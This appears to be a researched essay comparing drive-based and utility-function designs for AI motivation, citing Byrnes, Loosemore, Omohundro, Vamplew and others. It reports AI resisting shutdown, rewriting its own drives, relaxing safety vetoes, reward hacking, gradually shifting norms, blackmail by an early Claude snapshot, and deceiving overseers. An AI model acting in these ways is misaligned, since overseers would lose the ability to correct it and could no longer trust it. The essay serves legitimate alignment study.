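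The optimist replies that people care about the opinion of judges who can't catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody can gain a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. Byrnes notices that he dreads exposure even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet he readily disagrees with people in public, knowing it will annoy them. He concludes that he fears falling short of his self-image more than getting caught. One commenter is less sure and suggests that confidence in being right includes some expectation that other people will eventually agree.

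Byrnes concludes that an AI can behave well even when it has far more power than people, but only if its designers get its motives right. The evidence from humans is limited. His example of a leader who stayed sane and humble is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great but not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years. Even an absolute ruler depends on soldiers, farmers and doctors who could refuse to cooperate, whereas a superintelligent AI might not depend on anyone.

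### How strong sympathy should be

An AI that takes pride in following society's norms could still undermine their purpose. If norms forbid drugging people, it might shift the norms a little each year until people accepted the drugs. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, because an agent that can't follow its preferred plan looks for the closest plan that nothing forbids. Optimists reply that a far-sighted AI would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Pessimists object that pride was supposed to restrain the AI because it isn't about steering the future.

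Byrnes's best argument is about how strong the AI's sympathy should be. Extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive and lead to forced pleasure, while extremely weak sympathy would have no effect, so he reasons that some strength in between should influence the AI without overriding its other motives. He accepts that this argument isn't conclusive. If sympathy needed a weight of 0.3 to make the AI protect people but began to override their choices at 0.2, no setting would work. Even if there is a safe range, nobody knows where it is or whether it would stay the same as the AI became more capable.

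### When to stop updating reactions and values

One of Byrnes's two dilemmas concerns gut reactions. Suppose people label a robot's reports as honest or dishonest, and the robot learns to feel good about honest reports and bad about dishonest ones. If the labelling continues indefinitely, the robot will eventually face situations where the labels no longer match what people intended, and it will learn to earn the "honest" label instead of being honest. If the labelling stops, the robot's understanding of the world will keep changing while its reactions stay fixed, so a robot that learned to feel bad about false sentences might feel nothing about a misleading video.

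The other dilemma is whether designers should lock in a value such as "torture is bad". If they don't, they can't predict what the AI will want after it has learned much more. If they do, they rule out moral progress, and the fixed rule may stop working as intended when the world changes.

Byrnes finds every option unattractive, but he leans toward letting the AI keep updating and leaving its values unlocked, because people already live that way. He hopes the AI will use foresight to preserve the values it cares about. The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, since other people can usually resist someone whose values go wrong. An AI that only gives advice would postpone some of the difficulty, because the world would change less while it was thinking. But hard thinking about philosophy could change its ideas even if nothing else changed.

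A commenter suggested that the AI should predict where a series of changes to itself would lead and judge the result by its present values. It could then refuse a change that would end in torture, much as the mother in Hinton's analogy refuses to give up her instinct. The commenter also wanted the AI to defer somewhat to human feedback, so that it wouldn't defend every accidental quirk it started with.

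### What carries over to language models

All of this assumes that future AI will learn as Byrnes thinks the brain does, with rewards shaping its motives from the start. Today's leading systems are built on language models, which first learn to predict human-written text. They therefore learn concepts such as friendship and injury before developers reward them for anything, and they can imitate honest or compassionate people without a circuit for sympathy.

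The grounding problem may be easier to solve in such a model. Anthropic researchers found emotion concepts inside Claude, which is part of what Byrnes's first ingredient requires. In principle, developers could reward a model when its representation of the user's distress weakens. But the model might then learn to stop representing distress, much as a person looks away from suffering.

The weakness of the person-first route applies directly to language models. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, so a pleasing falsehood can score higher than an unwelcome truth. The dilemma about gut reactions takes a different form, because if developers fix a model's weights before release, its trained reactions stay the same in new situations until developers retrain it.

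*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a more hopeful view, proposing that people constantly simulate what others want and that satisfying those wishes often feels good in itself. An AI that gets better at following instructions must also get better at simulating people, so making AI more capable might also make it safer. A drive to fulfil preferences would also keep an AI from forcing pleasure on people, at least while it respected their existing wishes. But an agent can know what someone wants without being motivated to provide it, as Yoshida and Man's uncoupled helpers showed.

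*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether AI needs human instincts. It argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets that give it a chance to go rogue. Developers could then judge a language model by what it does in those situations, without asking whether it feels pride as a person would. The essay concedes that this doesn't answer every concern, including the worry that an AI with long-term goals will find a harmful plan that its principles don't forbid.

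## Can pseudo-instincts replace an explicit utility function?

The case for giving an AI drives instead of one explicit utility function has three premises:

1. Nobody can write human values down as a single function.
2. A capable agent that strongly pursues a wrong function will do harm.
3. Many weak drives restrain one another, so a mistake in any one of them does less damage.

A household robot built only to make the family smile might tell jokes through dinner and past bedtime. A robot with several drives, including ones to let people eat and sleep, would stop at those times.

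The first two premises also count against drives. A designer who can't write a function for human values may do no better at choosing seven drives and their weights, and a set of drives may itself be a utility function. The designer therefore needs to ask separately whether a utility function can describe the drives, whether drives are easier to specify, and whether they are safer, because the answers can differ.

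### Many weak constraints

The third premise is central to *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). The title refers to a thought experiment in which an AI programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks this could happen only in a design he calls Canonical Logical AI, which stores knowledge as explicit statements and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. In this design, one wrong goal statement can misdirect all of the system's actions.

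Loosemore's alternative to logical AI, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, consists of many simple elements linked by weak constraints. Each constraint is a slight pressure for certain elements to fit together, and the elements keep adjusting until they satisfy the constraints as well as they can. The system's goals are spread across the same network, so they have no single point of failure. A plan to make people happy by putting them on a dopamine drip fits the idea that happy people feel pleasure, but it clashes with what the system has learned about consent, protest and how happy people spend their days, and those clashes outweigh the one good fit. Loosemore adds that about seven billion intelligences of this kind already existed in the form of human beings, while nobody had built a logical AI with human-level abilities.

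The protection depends on the constraints failing independently. Suppose 21 constraints apply to a harmful plan, and the robot carries it out only if at least 11 of them wrongly favour it. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the robot goes ahead about one time in 1,000. If all 21 share a single cause of error, such as the same misleading training examples, it goes ahead one time in five.

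A critic who debated Loosemore online doubted that the errors would be independent and pointed out that nothing guarantees learned concepts will work in unfamiliar situations. Loosemore replied that the constraints are small and largely independent, so the rest of the network corrects a badly inconsistent belief. He accepted that nobody could prove such a system reliable.

Loosemore also argues that the dopamine-drip AI contradicts itself, because it knows that its reasoning can fail yet treats its conclusion as certain when its programmers protest. He predicts that such an AI would notice the contradiction and rewrite itself as a swarm system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Loosemore quotes, had warned that an AI instructed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore answers that an AI instructed to check with its programmers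 first would have to break that instruction before rewiring anyone.

That is a fair reply to the example, but the broader argument confuses mistakes about facts with mistakes in goals. Like Yoshida and Man's uncoupled helpers, an AI can know what its programmers meant and still have no motive to do it.

Language models now offer a partial test. Their knowledge is spread over a huge number of neural network connections, so they are closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical AI. They usually understand what people mean, unlike the literal-minded machines in the thought experiments. But the early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still sometimes chose blackmail, so spreading out an AI's motives doesn't by itself prevent harmful plans. Loosemore could reply that developers also train these models to earn a reward, which his design would not involve.

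### When drives add up to a utility function

A fixed weighted sum of drives is a utility function. If $d_i(o)$ is how well outcome $o$ serves drive $i$, and $w_i$ is that drive's fixed weight, then

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\, d_i(o)$$

gives every outcome a number. A robot that always picks the highest total is maximising $U$, whether or not its designer calls the terms care, play and fear.

If the weights change with the robot's condition, the utility function must also take that condition as an input. At 90 per cent charge the robot prefers an unfamiliar cupboard to its dock, and at 5 per cent it prefers the dock. No function of location alone can produce both choices, but a function of location and battery level can. It might give the cupboard 5 and the dock 2 at high charge, and the cupboard 1 and the dock 8 at low charge. Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula already takes the agent's internal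 state as its input.

If the outcome can include everything that has happened, every behaviour fits some utility function. A function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to everything else would describe even a broken robot spinning in circles, but it wouldn't predict anything. Describing drives as a utility function is therefore informative only if the function is simpler than a record of the robot's actions.

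### Two drives with vetoes

Vetoes can make even a simple case impossible to describe with a utility function. Suppose the robot has two drives, and it changes plan only if the new plan is better for one drive and no worse for the other:

| Plan | Curiosity | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Read the child a familiar story | 1 | 3 |
| Read the child a new story | 2 | 4 |
| Inspect a cupboard | 4 | 1 |

The robot will swap the familiar story for the new one. It won't switch from either story to the cupboard, because that would satisfy its care drive less, or from the cupboard to either story, because that would satisfy its curiosity drive less. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of plans it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

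A utility function can't represent these gaps as ties. If the cupboard tied with both stories, the stories would have to tie with each other, but the robot prefers the new one. What the robot ends up doing depends on where it started, but its choices never form a cycle.

Elliott Thornley has proposed using such gaps to build agents that don't resist being switched off. An agent with a utility function is neutral about shutdown only if staying on and switching off have exactly equal value, so even the smallest bonus for staying on would make it prefer to stay on. A gap is less sensitive to small changes. For example, raising the cupboard's care score from 1 to 1.5 still wouldn't make the robot leave either story for it.

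*Why Not Subagents?* challenges this approach. John Wentworth, who co-wrote it, had argued in his earlier essay *Why Subagents?* that a committee whose members can all veto a trade wastes nothing, even though no utility function describes its choices, but a colleague changed his mind. In the new essay's example, two friends who share a pizza both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. If each gives up one veto, they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

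The robot can make a similar gain. Suppose it starts the afternoon with the familiar story a quarter of the time and at the cupboard the rest of the time. It then gets one chance to switch, from the familiar story to the cupboard or from the cupboard to the new story. With both vetoes in place, it refuses either switch. Suppose it instead always accepts the first switch, and accepts the second one time in three:

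| Rule | Familiar story | Cupboard | New story | Average curiosity | Average care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| Relaxed vetoes | 0% | 75% | 25% | 3.50 | 1.75 |

Both averages rise, so a robot that could edit its own rules would have a reason to relax the vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that such changes continue until the preferences amount to a utility function.

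The essay acknowledges some gaps in its argument. The committee members must agree about which offers are likely to come, and the model makes them short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they negotiate. Critics add that the essay considers only one decision rule, in which the agent judges each swap separately. A robot that compared whole plans in advance could choose the better plan for this afternoon and still have no general preference between the cupboard and the new story.

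The critics' point shows that incomplete preferences needn't be wasteful. It is less reassuring about vetoes, because under the better plan the robot sometimes leaves a child's story to go to a cupboard, which the veto was meant to prevent.

### When goals reduce to one reward

Reinforcement learning researchers have a parallel debate about rewards. In "Reward is enough", David Silver and three colleagues proposed that maximising a single reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to navigate, use tools and build a company. In "Scalar reward is not enough", Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that agents need several separate rewards. They found the pebble collector alarmingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

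Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a robot can spend the day in one of three ways. Cleaning scores 10 for tidiness and 0 for care, staying with the child scores 0 and 10, and dividing its time scores 4 and 4. If tidiness has weight $w$ and care has weight $1-w$, the two extremes score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, while the compromise scores 4. One of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. A designer who cares most about the worse-served need would choose it. But the lower of the two scores can itself be used as a utility function, so this example counts against weighted sums, not against utility functions in general.

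Strict priorities are harder to reduce to one number. Suppose any gain in safety, however small, must outweigh any gain in tidiness. If safety came in whole units and tidiness ran from 0 to 10, a weight of 11 on safety would be enough. But reducing the risk of losing one unit by 0.1 percentage points would add only 0.011 to the total. With any finite weight, some reductions in risk would be too small to outweigh a gain in tidiness.

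Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that a single reward signal can't combine the two. They accept that part of the human prefrontal cortex may represent values in a common currency, but add that the exchange rates shift with hunger and thirst. This evidence is less decisive than they suggest, because a utility function that includes the animal's needs allows for shifting exchange rates.

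Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals reduce to one reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
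- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same experience to the start of two histories may shrink the difference between them by a factor, but never reverses it.

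The first four conditions guarantee a utility function over whole histories. The fifth lets a designer split that function into separate rewards, so the agent doesn't have to remember everything that has happened.

Some drives don't fit the standard framework because they violate one of these conditions. The two-veto robot violates completeness, strict priorities violate continuity, and a cap on average risk violates independence. For example, suppose a robot must clean as much as possible while keeping the chance of injury at or below 10 per cent. Fast cleaning scores 10 with a 20 per cent risk, slow cleaning scores 6 with no risk, and staying docked scores 0 with no risk. The robot chooses slow cleaning. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot cleans or stays docked. The fast plan's overall risk falls to 10 per cent and its average score is 5, against 3 for the slow plan, so the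 robot prefers the fast plan. A designer can prevent this reversal by applying the limit again after the toss.

A set point fails the fifth condition. If the robot wants exactly three apples, a history with three is better than one with two, but adding an apple to the start of both makes them four and three, which reverses the order. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, avoid the problem by letting the agent see a running total of its rewards, which they call its stock. Without discounting, the stock simply rises by the latest reward. The agent then maximises the expected value of

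$$f(x) = -|x|$$

where $x$ is the final stock. If the stock starts at −3 and each apple adds 1, the best total is zero, so the agent collects three apples and stops. If it starts at −2, the agent collects two.

The same method works with several needs at once, and Ávila Pires and colleagues list homeostatic regulation among its uses. They also trained a single agent to reach different chosen scores in Pong by changing only its starting stock. A utility function can therefore represent homeostasis as long as the agent can keep track of how much it already has.

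Some goals don't fit the framework. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that encoding a goal as a reward rules out options that can't be compared and values that have no common measure. Kolonin and Krykov want a separate utility for each need, but they also propose comparing needs in a universal currency, "survival energy", so the agent still uses a single number when it has to choose.

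### Motivation without maximisation

Some researchers reject the idea that animals maximise reward. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) point out that no organism collects as much food or water as it can. They propose that motivation evolved from taxis, the movement of simple animals towards attractive things and away from harmful ones. On their account, brains later used the same method to steer the body's internal condition, and pleasant and unpleasant feelings indicate which way to go.

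Their model gives each place $z$ an attractiveness $\gamma(z;\beta)$, where $\beta$ represents how much each need currently matters. The animal senses how fast the logarithm of attractiveness changes as it moves:

$$r(t) \approx \frac{d}{dt}\log \gamma(z(t);\beta(t))$$

An increase in attractiveness from 1 to 2 produces a total signal of about 0.69, as does an increase from 2 to 4, because the signal depends only on the relative change. Once the animal satisfies a need, $\beta$ changes and another need directs its movement.

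While the needs stay fixed, $\log\gamma$ works as a utility function, and the total reward for a round trip is zero, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The animal differs from a strict maximiser mainly in how hard it pursues the best place. If it follows the slope with a certain amount of random movement, it divides its time in proportion to attractiveness. With two places whose attractiveness is 3 and 1, it spends three-quarters of its time at the better one, whereas a strict maximiser would stay there permanently.

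Sennesh and Ramstead suggest testing the idea on the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm doesn't learn that one event predicts a later one, so its movements reflect its present needs rather than its expectations. Biologists have already mapped some of the neurons that would carry the signals. A simulation comparing this model with standard and homeostatic reinforcement learning is still a proposal.

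Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that copying the brain's reward functions into a machine is "precisely half the story". In his view, living things maximise entropy, roughly the variety of what they do and encounter, within constraints such as staying fed. Rewards belong to the constraints. He cites a measure called empowerment, which captures how much an agent's actions $A$ determine what happens next, $S$:

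$$I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $H$ is entropy. A robot that can enter whichever of four rooms it chooses has an empowerment of 2 bits, while a robot in a locked room has none. A robot that ends up in one of the four rooms at random, whatever it does, also has none, because it doesn't control the result.

Kiefer's stronger claim is that software agents have no real motivation because of the hardware they run on. Digital computers suppress the random fluctuations in their parts, while living bodies use such fluctuations to produce action. He argues that reward hacking is a symptom of this lack of motivation. If he is right, a program with drives fails for the same reason as one with a utility function.

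However, a simpler explanation for reward hacking is that the reward differs from what the designer wanted. Living hardware doesn't prevent it, since rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres have pressed a lever for stimulation instead of eating. An agent that tried to keep its options open would also have a reason to resist being locked in or switched off.

### Are drives easier to specify?

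Vamplew and colleagues argue that several rewards are usually easier to write than one reward that covers everything. A squirrel may behave as if it maximises survival, but an engineer can't work out how to build one from that goal alone. Separate rewards for hunger, pain and shelter give the engineer a place to start. Different experts can also check different rewards, so a child psychologist could review the household robot's care drive without knowing how its battery works.

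Separate rewards also make an agent easier to correct later. Vamplew and colleagues propose that the agent learn good behaviour for many possible trade-offs in advance, and that people then select one and review the results. If a new baby makes quiet more important, the parents can choose a different trade-off without retraining the robot. The agent can also recognise a trade-off it has never faced. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. If there is time, the control system asks a person what to do or shuts down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system acts at once and people review the decision afterwards.

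Someone still has to choose the trade-offs, and the number of choices grows quickly with the number of drives. Seven drives need seven weights, and each drive may strengthen or weaken the other six, which adds 42 possible influences.

Loosemore's design makes specification even harder. Many of his elements have no clear meaning on their own, so a programmer can't find the one for honesty and adjust it. A small set of named drives is easier to inspect, but it has less of the redundancy that Loosemore relies on.

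The alternative, learning a utility function by watching people, is difficult because, as Sennesh and Ramstead stress, behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values. Someone who takes an umbrella on a sunny day may dislike being even slightly wet, or may have misread the forecast. Knowledge of human drives can narrow the possible explanations, as Sarma and Hay hoped, even if the machine's own motives take another form.

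### Would an agent keep its instincts?

Carefully chosen drives are of little use if the agent replaces them. Omohundro (2007) predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as explicit utility functions. He uses "drives" to mean tendencies, rather than built-in motives, that he expects in advanced AI of any design unless developers counteract them.

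In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro argued that an agent has to consider changes to its own software carefully because they affect everything it does afterwards. The agent also expects its later versions to make further changes and wants those to serve its present goals, so it has to state the goals clearly. Inconsistent preferences also waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend a fortune travelling in circles. An agent that examines itself can remove such weaknesses before competitors exploit them.

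Changing drives aren't necessarily inconsistent in this way. Suppose the robot unpacks a box each morning out of curiosity and repacks it each evening out of tidiness. It uses energy and the box ends up where it started, but each action satisfies a need. Omohundro defines exploitation as losing resources without compensating benefit by the agent's own values, and the robot does benefit. The two-veto robot doesn't cycle.

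Changing drives cause a more serious problem when the robot can edit itself. At 5 per cent charge, it might approve an edit that permanently makes recharging more important, because its present urges favour it, but at full charge it would reject the same edit. To judge the edit consistently, it has to consider all its future states together, including those in which its battery is full and a child needs help. A function that does this is close to an explicit utility function. The robot may therefore need one to protect its drives, even if it never uses one for everyday choices.

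Omohundro expects agents to protect their utility functions in most circumstances, but he mentions exceptions that follow from the agent's existing goals. For example, an agent might adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, because showing rivals this desire would deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor agent might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated agent might accept changes that preserve some of its goals rather than be destroyed.

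Loosemore predicts the opposite change, from a utility function to a network of weak constraints. Neither he nor Omohundro offers an experiment, and both reason from what a sufficiently intelligent system would find sensible. Omohundro's prediction is better supported, because an agent has an obvious reason to preserve whatever it currently wants, whereas Loosemore's requires the agent to see its own goal as a mistake. The same reasoning suggests that an agent that already cared for others would try to keep caring, as in Hinton's comparison with a mother who keeps her maternal instinct.

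A designer could try to prevent the agent from changing its drives, as Waser proposed for moral emotions. Omohundro doubts that this would work. He imagines an AI that feels nauseous at the thought of editing its code, so it builds a second program without the aversion. Even if the agent couldn't change its drives, the designer would still face Byrnes's dilemma about whether to keep an AI's values fixed while its understanding continues to change.

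### Are many weak drives safer?

If a designer divides every drive's weight by ten, every action's total score falls by the same factor, so the robot makes the same choices and behaves no more gently. Drives restrain one another only when they favour different actions. Drives for quiet, tidiness and comfort, for example, might all favour carrying a toddler who needs to learn to walk. Adding drives helps only if one of them covers what the designer forgot.

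Set points, diminishing returns and the random movement in Sennesh and Ramstead's model can also make an agent less extreme. A designer can put the first two into an explicit utility function as easily as into a set of drives. Most of Metoyer's agents with a free reset button failed to learn their task, so a ceiling on reward from needs doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

Vetoes restrain an agent more directly, but too many can stop it from acting. If seven drives each held a veto, and each independently had an even chance of allowing a proposed change, only one change in 128 would pass. Such a robot would rarely do anything rash or useful, and in a fire its inaction could be fatal. Giving vetoes to only one or two drives makes the robot more useful but leaves fewer safeguards against mistakes.

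Separate drives may still improve safety by helping people notice problems. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent with one reward can explain only that its action scored highest, while an agent with several can report what it gave up and what it gained in return. A parent could learn that the robot ignored a cry because it gave too much weight to its battery, and could then correct that weight. Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they couldn't follow. An agent that could rewrite its own rules might also relax the vetoes meant to protect people, as the robot did when it agreed to leave the familiar story for the cupboard.
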